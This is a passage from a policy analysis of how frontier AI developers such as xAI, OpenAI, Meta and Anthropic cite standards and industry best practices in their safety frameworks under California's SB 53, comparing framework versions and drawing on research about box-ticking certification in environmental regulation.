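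METR also compared the policies with one another. Its first comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), covered only the three policies that predated Seoul. The December 2025 update covers all twelve and identifies nine shared elements. Every policy includes deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updates, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Only nine have capability thresholds, and only seven commit to bringing out a model's full abilities during testing. METR describes what companies wrote and warns that indexing the documents does not mean endorsing them.

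The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the industry has to its own standards body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023 and planned a public library of solutions to support best practices (Anthropic (2023)). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and staff of the six member firms sit on the Forum's board, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Under the criteria in the Forum's *Membership*, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. xAI is not a member and has removed a reference to the Forum from its framework.

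The Forum's documents are more specific and more recent than the Seoul commitments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists five technical reports:

- assessing a model's capabilities (April 2025);
- classifying risks and setting thresholds (June 2025);
- mitigations (June 2025);
- third-party assessments (August 2025);
- managing advanced cyber risks (February 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum also published shorter briefs through July 2026, on topics such as incident response and the security of AI agents. A developer could use these reports for items 2, 3, 5 and 8 of the statutory list. However, the Forum describes its report on capability assessments only as a "snapshot of current practices." When it introduced the series, the Forum also wrote that twelve published frameworks demonstrated "a growing industry consensus." Those frameworks do show agreement that companies should publish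 frameworks, but companies can still disagree about what to put in them.

### A newer agreement on outside audits

The widest agreement on outside checking is a two-page accord that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed frontier developers should have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all of this. They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

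The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding." But if Northlake, the hypothetical developer, copied the accord's commitment to hire an external auditor into its frontier AI framework, California could penalize it for not hiring one.

It is too early to call external auditing a best practice based on the accord alone. The signatories agreed on what companies should do, but the accord doesn't show how many are doing it. Microsoft and Amazon, both Forum members, did not sign.

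### The circularity argument

The argument that the third category is circular goes as follows:

1. A large frontier developer must describe how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices.
2. Neither statute gives anyone outside the industry a role in deciding what those practices are.
3. The evidence for a consensus is therefore mostly what developers publish or sign.
4. These are largely the same developers that the clause binds. All six Forum members, for example, signed the Seoul commitments and wrote policies that METR compared.
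5. So a developer can satisfy this part of the clause by citing a description of what it already does.

The legislatures' finding that publishing a framework is already an industry best practice seems to make the problem worse, because Northlake could argue that it incorporates a best practice simply by publishing its own. A court would probably reject this argument, because a separate provision already requires publication and the argument would make the standards clause redundant. In the same finding, the New York State Legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures," which is hard to reconcile with letting each company decide what counts as best.

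The argument's weakest step is from the fourth premise to the fifth. The industry develops its practices collectively, but the clause applies to each company separately, so a company that does less than its competitors can't cite its own conduct as the consensus. In METR's December 2025 comparison, for example, xAI was not among the seven companies that committed to bringing out a model's full abilities, or the nine that specified when they would run evaluations. A developer in that position would have to adopt the practices, explain why it had not, or leave a visible gap.

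The argument is much stronger against the leading companies, whose own policies make up most of the evidence. It is also strong against the industry as a whole, because if every developer weakened the same safeguard, the consensus would weaken too and none of them would fall short of it.

### Why companies write the practices

One reply is that the companies hold much of the necessary knowledge. A developer can test an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, and it sees how people try to misuse the models it has released. Outsiders usually need the developer's permission to run such tests and its records to learn about the misuse. Waiting for a formal committee to write a standard would also take years, as it did for ISO/IEC 42001.

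The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested frontier models for three years, seems to accept much of this reasoning. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute warned that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. It still offered to work with developers on best practices that could later inform formal standards, and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

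Another reply is that outsiders have shaped the practices from the beginning. METR proposed the basic design before any company had a policy, and it still checks how well some of the safeguards work. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In December 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed ten principles for responsible AI development drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

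METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written for an imaginary developer. It is based mainly on the EU Code, but also on SB 53 and METR's list of common elements. It quotes the standards clause in a footnote, and a key shows which text comes from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from elsewhere. METR warns that it does not consider the template state of the art and is not recommending it. If several developers copied it anyway, their frameworks would look like a consensus even if none of them had decided that its contents were best.

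These replies are good reasons for companies to help write the practices, but weaker reasons for them to have the final say. METR could propose a policy design but could not stop a company from removing part of it. An industry standards body would not necessarily change this, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning theirs without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

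### Where developers agree: testing for biological and cyber risks

Few practices are closer to an industry consensus than evaluating models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. Ten of the twelve policies in METR's 2025 comparison name both risks. Of the other two, Naver's covers biochemical weapons but does not list cyberattacks, and Cohere's covers malware but not biological weapons. The Forum has published on both subjects, including a July 2026 brief on testing for them in multiple languages. A large frontier developer that did neither kind of testing would find it very hard to claim that it followed industry best practice.

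The agreement becomes thinner when it comes to what a test must show. The versions METR quoted in 2025 measure biological risk in different ways:

- Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and use a weapon.
- OpenAI asked whether it gave novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021.
- xAI's criterion for deployment was that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries.

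xAI's figure mostly measures whether a model refuses, so a very capable model could meet it. The first two measure capability, but "significantly" and "meaningful" leave plenty of room for judgment. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones (Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026)).

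The difference between common and best practice matters here too. Ten of the twelve companies name both risks, but only seven commit to testing that tries to overcome refusals and bring out everything a model can do. If Northlake runs a quick test on a model that refuses most questions, it is testing for biological risk, as most of the industry does, but it could badly underestimate what the model would do for someone who got around the refusals.

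### Where they differ: when to stop

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine policies and conditions for halting development in eight, but only six companies had both. The conditions also varied a great deal. The table summarizes the versions that METR quoted in December 2025.

| Developer | What it wrote about stopping |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It would pause training if a model needed stronger security that was not yet in place |
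| Microsoft | It would pause development and deployment if it could not sufficiently mitigate a risk |
| OpenAI | It would halt development at its "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards; its leadership makes the final decisions and may accept remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind | It would proceed if it judged the risk acceptable, and could weigh the benefits of releasing model weights openly |
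| Amazon | It would not deploy a model without adequate safeguards; METR listed no condition for halting development |
| NVIDIA | It had "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" |

METR counted NVIDIA among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, although the quoted sentence does not specify when a pause would be necessary. Counting policies can therefore overstate how much companies agree.

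Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause, in version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic now thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Otherwise it might fall behind, which it argues would be bad for safety. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards.

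The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change and OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the company's internal safety group. Anthropic's new position is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below its thresholds. If METR repeated its count and no other policy had changed, the number of policies with conditions for halting development would probably fall from eight to seven.

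The term "responsible scaling policy" no longer precisely describes a best practice. The version history in METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in 2026 alone. If Northlake's framework said it followed the responsible scaling policy without giving a version number, readers could not tell whether Northlake had promised to pause.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In version 3.0, Anthropic moved some measures into the industry-wide recommendations, including the fourth of five security levels that the research organization RAND defines for protecting model weights. Companies rarely publish this distinction between what they think the industry should do and what they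 will commit to doing alone.

Several developers might all prefer a rule requiring them to pause at a certain level of risk, yet each might refuse to adopt it first for fear of losing ground. No consensus would form, so the standards clause would give none of them a reason to act. A law that imposed the same pause on all of them could remove that fear, but the clause only requires developers to describe how they use practices the industry has already accepted.

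Northlake could reasonably write that it follows industry-consensus best practice by testing its models for biological and cyber capabilities. Making the same claim about halting development would mislead readers, because there is no single practice to follow. Northlake would have to state its own condition for stopping and name the person who can order a halt.

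## What developers have written about standards in their frameworks

Developers have written very little about standards in their frameworks. Apart from some references to information security, xAI and OpenAI each cover the subject in two sentences, and Meta names no standard in a 44-page document. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

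Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, noted that proposals for managing frontier AI risk drew on both developers' frameworks and older risk management standards. The relation between the two, however, often stayed implicit. The standards clause asks developers to describe that relation, and six questions help to show how well they have done so:

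1. Does the developer name a document?
2. Does it give an edition or a provision?
3. Does it connect the document to a particular practice?
4. Does it explain where it departs from the document?
5. Can an outsider check the claim?
6. Has the wording changed between versions?

The longer of the two invented Northlake statements on shutting down AI agents does well on the first five. It names the subcategory and edition of the AI RMF, describes the practice and states what Northlake can't do. The statements by xAI, OpenAI and Meta do much worse.

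### Which document counts for SB 53

A large frontier developer must comply with its frontier AI framework, so it matters which document that is. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law. It has also kept its older Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic announced shortly before SB 53 took effect that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

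Both companies therefore have a voluntary policy as well as the framework that California can enforce. If Anthropic stopped following a standard that it mentioned only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it probably wouldn't breach the duty to comply with its framework, although the rules on misleading statements could still apply.

xAI (2025) wrote on 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, that its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework complied with California's act. Its June 2026 successor has the same title but does not mention California. It is presumably still xAI's SB 53 framework, since xAI does not appear to have published another.

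Meta's April 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* does not mention SB 53 either, but parts of it resemble the law. Meta treats a model trained with 10^26 operations as frontier AI, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total, and plans to give authorities summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. Meta probably wrote the framework partly with California in mind, though the company may use a separate document to comply.

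*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. For three of the companies, the latest versions were Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026), Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2026) and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025). The collection includes separate compliance documents for Anthropic and OpenAI but none for these three, so they probably use their existing frameworks to comply with SB 53. The lack of separate documents does not show whether those frameworks cite standards. Amazon's framework dates from about seven months before the standards clause entered the bill, so Amazon can't have written it in response to the clause.

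### xAI in December 2025

In its December text, xAI wrote that it "references standards such as" NIST's AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, along with best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, including "red-teaming protocols." It said it evaluates all of these during annual reviews and integrates them into its benchmarks and safeguards.

The passage includes a national document, an international one and an industry source, probably because xAI wrote the framework for SB 53. But xAI did not specify an edition or provision of either standard, or identify a Forum publication. "References" is also ambiguous, because a company could use the word whether it follows a standard closely or only consults it occasionally.

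xAI offered one example of how it used these documents: "aligning WMDP with biosecurity consensus." WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is unclear what aligning a public test would involve. xAI may have meant that it checks whether the questions match what biosecurity experts consider dangerous.

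xAI also did not specify where the consensus comes from. The Forum is the most likely source, since neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets out which biological knowledge is dangerous. xAI reviewed WMDP scores before deployment but set no limit on them, so the example did not affect any stated rule for releasing a model. Its 1-in-20 limit on restricted biology and chemistry queries applied to a different test, which xAI had developed internally with the biosecurity group SecureBio.

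xAI made much better use of outside documents elsewhere in the same framework. It restricted its models from giving detailed help with acquiring or producing certain pathogens and chemicals, and it identified them by pointing to three lists:

- the US Select Agents list;
- the list of the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinates export controls;
- Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

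Filters monitored conversations for this material and blocked responses. An outsider could pick a Schedule 1 chemical and test whether Grok, xAI's model, refused to help make it.

These are government and treaty lists, not standards in the usual sense, and xAI did not mention them in its passage on standards. They still do better on the second, third and fifth questions than anything in that passage, and the reference to them is only one line long.

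### xAI in June 2026

xAI (2026) kept the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 in its June text but removed the Forum, the red-teaming example and the WMDP example. It still writes that it integrates the standards into "benchmarks and safeguards," but no longer gives any example of how.

It also removed the three lists of pathogens and chemicals and both numerical limits for deployment: the 1-in-20 limit on restricted queries and the requirement that a model be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. METR had earlier noted that xAI's policy relied on quantitative benchmarks more heavily than most, but the June text names no benchmarks. xAI therefore probably dropped the WMDP example as part of a wider change, not because it had reconsidered its use of standards.

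xAI doesn't appear to have explained any of this. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other account of any of xAI's four revisions. In the latest one, Zhu counted 24 commitments that xAI weakened, removed or moved elsewhere, 10 that it strengthened and 10 that it added. SB 53 does not define the "material" modifications that a developer must justify. Dropping one example from a sentence about standards may not qualify, but dropping both numerical limits for deployment probably does.

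The EU Code, by contrast, clearly influenced the June text. Its headings run from risk identification to risk analysis, risk acceptance, safety mitigations and security mitigations. METR (2025) used the same sequence in its template framework, which draws mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The EU's term "systemic risk", absent in December, appears throughout the June text, and California's term "catastrophic risk" no longer appears. xAI also added harmful manipulation to its list of risks and now promises to maintain a "Security Goal", another of the Code's terms, identifying the attackers it intends to stop.

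xAI credits the Code in two footnotes, one for terminology and one for its choice of four main risks. It does not mention the Code in its passage on standards. That passage therefore names two documents whose influence on the framework is hard to find and leaves out the one that shaped most of its structure. Since the Code plausibly counts as industry-consensus best practice, xAI could have given a much fuller account of its approach to standards just by describing what it had taken from the Code.

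### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI writes that its approach to frontier risk is "informed by emerging national and international AI risk management standards," and names ISO 42001 and the NIST AI RMF. It also draws on METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies and on "industry best practices," which it does not identify. Like xAI's December text, OpenAI's includes something for each category in the standards clause.

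OpenAI does not specify an edition or provision of the NIST or ISO standard, or connect either standard to any practice. Its framework has three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, but OpenAI does not link any of these tiers to either standard.

The same sentence includes "frontier safety laws in relevant jurisdictions" among the standards. Read literally, this means that OpenAI responds to SB 53's requirement about standards partly by stating that it has taken account of laws such as SB 53.

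OpenAI commits to assessing its framework at least once every 12 months, and the factors its legal team may consider include "new industry best practices and standards." If NIST finishes its draft guidance on measuring uplift, for example, the next assessment would be an obvious time to consider it. But OpenAI has not promised to adopt any new standard or to explain why it declined one.

The most precise outside reference in OpenAI's framework is to the EU Code. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on each of its most capable models. It does not consider an update necessary if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under "Appendix 2.2 of the Code of Practice." A reader can look up the appendix and see which decision depends on it. OpenAI could have referred to NIST or ISO in the same way.

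OpenAI's document is its full frontier AI framework under California law, but only the public summary of a Safety and Security Framework under European law. The European AI Office may therefore have a more detailed account of how OpenAI uses standards than California's Attorney General does.

### What OpenAI relied on from January to May

Zhu dates OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework to 28 May, so the company must have relied on something else when SB 53 took effect in January. The only earlier OpenAI framework in Zhu's collection still current at that point is the second version of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. METR also used that version when it compared developers' policies.

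OpenAI most likely relied on the Preparedness Framework for those five months. This is an inference, because OpenAI does not say in the May document what applied before it, and Zhu's collection could have missed a separate compliance document.

If the inference is right, OpenAI spent almost five months under SB 53 with a framework published before the standards clause existed. That framework might have mentioned standards anyway, but OpenAI could not have written it to meet the clause. OpenAI also acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the newer document, which uses the definition in California's law. OpenAI schedules its annual assessments from the date the law took effect, which suggests it accepts that its duties began in January.

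### Meta's unnamed best practices

Meta does not name a NIST publication, an ISO standard, the EU Code or the Frontier Model Forum in its framework or the appendices. It writes that its governance structure "integrates risk management standards across the company," and that "evolving standards or industry best practices" could change its definition of frontier AI, but it does not identify these standards.

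Meta is more specific about how it tests models. It promises to "follow best practices for elicitation," which means bringing out everything a model can do, and gives examples. It may train a version of the model that does not refuse requests. It gives AI agents suitable software tools and ample computing power, and reviews records of their work for failures that would be easy to fix. It also promises to publish details of its elicitation with the test results, so outsiders could compare the details with the results.

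Unlike xAI and OpenAI, which name sources without describing what they took from them, Meta describes the practice but doesn't name a source. Readers learn more about how Meta works, but they can't tell whose best practices these are or whether Meta left any out.

If this is Meta's SB 53 framework, the company could argue that the passage on elicitation describes how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices. It would have much more trouble pointing to a description of its approach to national or international standards. Meta also names several tests and gives example passing scores, such as refusing or answering safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test of requests that could support biological weapons. These scores are easier to check than a general claim to follow a standard, though a benchmark isn't a standard in the usual sense.

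Meta appended a change log to the April version, and none of the entries concerns standards. One entry records that the measure for a model at the "critical" threshold changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations." The log gives no reason for this change, even though Meta promises elsewhere in the framework to include justifications.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework had gone through four versions by July 2026. According to Zhu, Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosts the document, so readers can't compare their wording with the current text. The changelog is still available, but none of its entries mentions standards. They cover risk tiers, capability thresholds and terminology.

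Zhu reproduces one passage on security from the current version, in which Anthropic writes that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed, using methods such as penetration testing and incident response rehearsals. The passage names no standard, and neither it nor the changelog shows whether Anthropic names one elsewhere in the document.

Zhu treats this passage as what remains of a more detailed commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Before version 3.0, the policy committed Anthropic to develop plans for auditing its security program. Anthropic expected the plans to include checks on whether a sample of controls worked, and testing by experts who had won recognition in competitions. The newer wording is vaguer, but it is in the document that California can enforce.

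Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists ISO/IEC 42001:2023, specifying the edition, among the company's external certifications. That page is not part of Anthropic's SB 53 framework, so the company could let the certification lapse without breaching the framework, unless the framework contains the same claim.

### How visible the changes are

The sixth question is hard for an outsider to answer because developers' accounts of their revisions are incomplete. Zhu examined twelve revisions by seven developers and compared each material change with what the developer had published about it. Developers had published accounts of eight of the revisions, but in those accounts they did not clearly identify 252 of the 392 material changes, or 64%. For about half of the 252, they named the general subject of the change, and for the rest they did not mention the change.

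The percentage is approximate because AI models did much of the coding for this study and no other person checked it independently of Zhu. The models often disagreed about whether an account had identified a change fully or only partly, but they agreed much more on whether the change was material.

Microsoft's February 2026 revision had the least complete account of its changes. Its six-item log clearly identified 3 of 21 material changes. One item reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations." Microsoft changed how often it commits to discussing improvements to the framework, from every six months to at least every twelve. It seems to have relaxed its schedule to match SB 53's annual minimum.

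Google DeepMind also made one of its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research less specific. The threshold used to mention progress at about twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Since September 2025 it has referred only to "historical rates," although the company's announcement described its definitions as sharper. Readers could just as easily miss the change if a developer replaced "ISO/IEC 42001:2023" with "relevant international standards."

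Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons that show every edit in five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. It provides only a short changelog for its compliance framework, which has legal force. Most changes to the voluntary policy are therefore easier to follow than changes to the compliance framework.

### The general statements compared

The table applies the six questions to general statements about standards and best practices. It leaves out references to information security.

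| Question | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document named? | AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001; no particular Forum document | AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO 42001 and AI RMF; also METR's proposal | None |
| Edition or provision? | No | No | No | No |
| Connected to a practice? | One unclear example | Only to "benchmarks and safeguards" | No | Yes, for elicitation |
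| Departures explained? | No | No | No | No |
| Can an outsider check it? | Hardly | No | No | Partly, against published test reports |
| Changed between versions? | Later shortened | Forum and examples removed, without explanation | No earlier version apparent | Change log lists nothing on standards |

No company explains where it departs from a standard. This is the least surprising result in the table, because a company would first have to say which parts of the standard it follows.

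### Why security references are more specific

xAI and OpenAI write differently about information security. In December 2025 xAI claimed to have "implemented appropriate information security standards" but did not name any. In June 2026 xAI wrote that it had adopted its standards "based on the NIST 800-171 Rev.3 framework," with support from SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. OpenAI lists four ISO standards and the same type of evaluation.

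| Question | xAI, June 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Document named? | SP 800-171 | ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701 |
| Edition or provision? | Revision 3; no provision | No |
| Connected to a practice? | Encryption, access controls and monitoring for model weights | A security and privacy program covering model weights, training data and customer data |
| Departures explained? | No | No |
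| Can an outsider check it? | With access to the audit report | Partly, through the ISO 27001 certificate and its scope |
| Changed between versions? | Standard added since December | No earlier version apparent |

These references are better than the general ones, but they still omit a lot. xAI does not state how many of the requirements in Revision 3 it meets. It also lists the same three practices for protecting model weights (encryption, access controls and monitoring) as it did in December, so the new citation may describe work that xAI was already doing.

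OpenAI says its program is "aligned with" the four ISO standards and separately mentions certification to ISO 27001, which is a much stronger claim. OpenAI does not say which teams or systems the certificate covers. ISO 27018 and 27701 concern personal data, so they have little to do with protecting model weights from theft.

Security standards contain requirements a company can meet or fail, whereas the AI RMF does not, which may partly explain the difference. It doesn't fully explain it, because OpenAI is only "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001, which also contains requirements and to which Anthropic is certified.

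A better explanation is that developers need security credentials for other reasons. Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate before they trust a supplier with their data, and government contracts can require compliance with SP 800-171. OpenAI's program covers customer data as well as model weights. A company that has paid for the audits can cite them in its framework at almost no extra cost. Far fewer customers are likely to demand proof that a developer follows the AI RMF when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

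Security is also easier to write about, because companies broadly agree on methods such as encryption. The developers name whole standards but don't map them to their controls, possibly because a mapping could help attackers.

The EU Code may matter as well, since security is the only area in which its signatories are asked about standards. xAI's two versions fit this explanation. xAI named no security standard in the December version, which it wrote for California, but named one, with its revision number, after reorganizing the document around the Code. That is only one case, and xAI may have finished an assessment against SP 800-171 in the six months between versions. OpenAI's framework doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because OpenAI wrote it for both laws at once.

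## Whether the requirement produces box-ticking citation

xAI and OpenAI each name the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 in their frameworks without identifying a specific practice that comes from either. This looks like box-ticking citation, in which a company names a standard to satisfy the law without showing that it changed any practice. But a company may follow a standard closely and describe it badly, so the sentences don't prove much about the practice behind them. A more serious charge is that the standards clause encourages sentences like these.

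### The charge, premise by premise

The charge can be set out as an argument:

1. A developer can satisfy the standards clause with almost any reference to a standard.
2. Such a reference costs very little to write.
3. Neither state requires anyone to check it.
4. So developers will cite standards without changing what they do.

Americans for Responsible Innovation applies a version of the first premise to SB 53 as a whole, arguing that nothing in the law prevents a large company from saying, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks." Under the description reading, a developer could say the same about standards. The UK's Modern Slavery Act, as Parliament passed it in 2015, made this option explicit. It required large companies to publish a yearly statement on slavery in their supply chains, but let them comply by stating that they had taken no steps.

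The Carnegie Endowment gives the usual reply, that the law binds a company to whatever it writes. This helps only when a framework contains commitments, and Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new version. From January 2027, New York's requirement of a description "in detail" should rule out the emptiest sentences. But Northlake, the invented developer, could describe in detail how its lawyers review new standards every quarter and still adopt none of them.

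Writing a framework takes little effort. METR has released a template into the public domain, in an editable format with example language and placeholders, and a developer could fill it in within days. Following a standard costs far more, since a company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to set up the system to be audited and pay the auditors. But the developer chooses how precisely to word its references to standards, and precise wording increases its legal exposure, so a vague reference both takes less work and carries less legal risk.

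The third premise is also true, and few people check voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardized external audits exist. Requiring a check wouldn't immediately solve this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) surveys bills that would license outside bodies to assess AI systems and reports that many acknowledge that standards for these assessments are lacking.

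Some outsiders, such as the campaign group The Midas Project, do track changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* accuses OpenAI of evading its Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had classified the model as "High" in cybersecurity, which the group says should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. The group could make this accusation only because OpenAI had written down a classification and a consequence. OpenAI's statement that ISO 42001 "informed" its approach gives outsiders nothing similar to check.

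The premises are therefore mostly sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A developer that already does what the standard recommends has no reason to change its practice. This is probably common, because the state AI bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice, according to CSIS. A duty to document practices can also change a company's behavior even when nobody checks the result, because someone there has to find out what the company actually does. Evidence from other industries helps show how often that happens.

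### How a true citation can mislead

Suppose an insurer reads Northlake's framework before deciding whether to cover the company against a catastrophic accident. The framework begins, "We draw on leading international standards." Any company could write this sentence, so the insurer learns nothing about Northlake from it.

Northlake then mentions its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers the team that runs its customer-support chatbot. The certificate is genuine, but it doesn't cover the staff who test models for weapons-related abilities. Northlake also promises to apply the AI RMF, but almost any conduct would satisfy that promise.

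None of these statements is false, and Northlake never claimed that an outsider had found its models safe. But the insurer's form has a box for whether the applicant follows a recognized AI standard, and an underwriter ticks "yes" and lowers the premium as if an outsider had made that finding.

Courts can make a similar mistake. In *Working Law* (2016), Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. Because the law was broad and ambiguous, managers had a large part in deciding what compliance meant, and nearly every company adopted an antidiscrimination policy. Judges then came to treat such policies as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law regulates help shape what it means.

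The same process could affect the standards clause, because neither state defines its main terms. If xAI's and OpenAI's short passages go unchallenged for several years, a third developer could argue that everyone understands "incorporating" to require only two sentences, and the Attorney General would then be objecting to an established custom.

Edelman's concern is in one way more serious under SB 53. Civil rights law prohibits discrimination, so a court can decide whether an employer discriminated, whatever the employer's policy says. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety, so a court can ask only whether the company kept its promises and told the truth, and it has little to examine if the framework makes no promises about standards.

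Symbolic policies may still be useful. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book, raises the question of under what conditions they might be effective. Research on environmental standards suggests part of an answer.

### Certified factories

ISO 14001 is a management-system standard like ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers a company's effects on the environment. The Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000), based on a two-year investigation, concluded that ISO 14001 could be an excellent tool if companies implemented it conscientiously. The report also warned that the standard "was not intended as a policy instrument" and could backfire without transparency and accountability.

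Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, tested whether certified facilities really did perform better. They compared the environmental performance of certified and uncertified facilities, and separated the certified ones by how well they had implemented the standard:

| Facilities with a certificate | Environmental performance compared with uncertified facilities |
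|---|---|
| All | No significant difference |
| Low-quality implementers | No significant difference |
| High-quality implementers | Better |

Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains that the low-quality implementers had not invested much time or money in maintaining and updating their management systems. They had the same certificate as the others, so a customer could not have told the two groups apart from the certificate alone.

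Similarly, a survey of all US holders of ISO 14001 certificates found that facilities were more likely to report environmental improvements if they had built the standard into their daily operations. But these improvements were self-reported. A well-run factory might also both implement a standard carefully and pollute less for other reasons, so neither result proves that careful implementation caused the better performance.

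These findings partly support the charge of box-ticking, because they show that companies can obtain a certificate without improving. They also suggest that the same standard can accompany improvement when a company takes it seriously. To tell the two kinds of company apart, a reader would need to know how each one incorporates the standard. The standards clause requires developers to describe this, but their general statements leave it out.

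Decoupling, a gap between certification and implementation, is probably easier under the standards clause than under ISO 14001. Auditors had at least visited the certified factories, whereas a developer can cite the AI RMF without anyone visiting. However, only a handful of companies are subject to the clause, and journalists and campaign groups watch them more closely than they watch most factories.

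Nobody is likely to repeat this study for ISO/IEC 42001 soon. Researchers can measure how much factories pollute, but there is no agreed measure of how much catastrophic risk each frontier developer creates, and there are too few developers for a statistical comparison.

### Factories that had to write a plan

The best evidence against the charge of box-ticking comes from management-based regulation, which requires companies to plan and manage their own risks. Massachusetts, for example, required manufacturers to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals, but did not set an emissions limit or require a particular technology.

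Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 states that adopted management-based regulations for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Using several years of data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, she found that plants subject to the rules reduced the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did, and were more likely to take steps to create less pollution in the first place. A state could therefore improve companies' behavior without telling them how much to improve.

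*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper, also found benefits from softer rules. The federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 had a significant effect on toxic releases, and state programs that made prevention cheaper led to significant reductions. Programs that strengthened monitoring could either raise or lower the releases that companies reported, depending on how well regulators could verify the reports.

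That last result is a reason for caution about all of this research, because companies report their own toxic releases. If regulators can't verify a report, a company may be able to improve its figures without reducing its pollution.

The studies are relevant to SB 53 as a whole, since it makes developers write and follow a plan for managing their own risks. They are much less relevant to the standards clause, which is one item in that plan. The plants Bennear studied had to work out how to reduce their use of chemicals, and there is no sign that naming a standard contributed to the result. A defender of SB 53 can therefore cite her findings to support the duty to write a framework, but would need other evidence to defend the standards clause.

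The effect may also be smaller for AI developers. A factory that finds a way to use less solvent can save money, so planning may pay for itself, whereas a developer that tests a model more thoroughly may find a reason to delay its release. Planning could still help the developer find cheap improvements, such as removing unnecessary access to model weights, but it has less reason to look for expensive ones.

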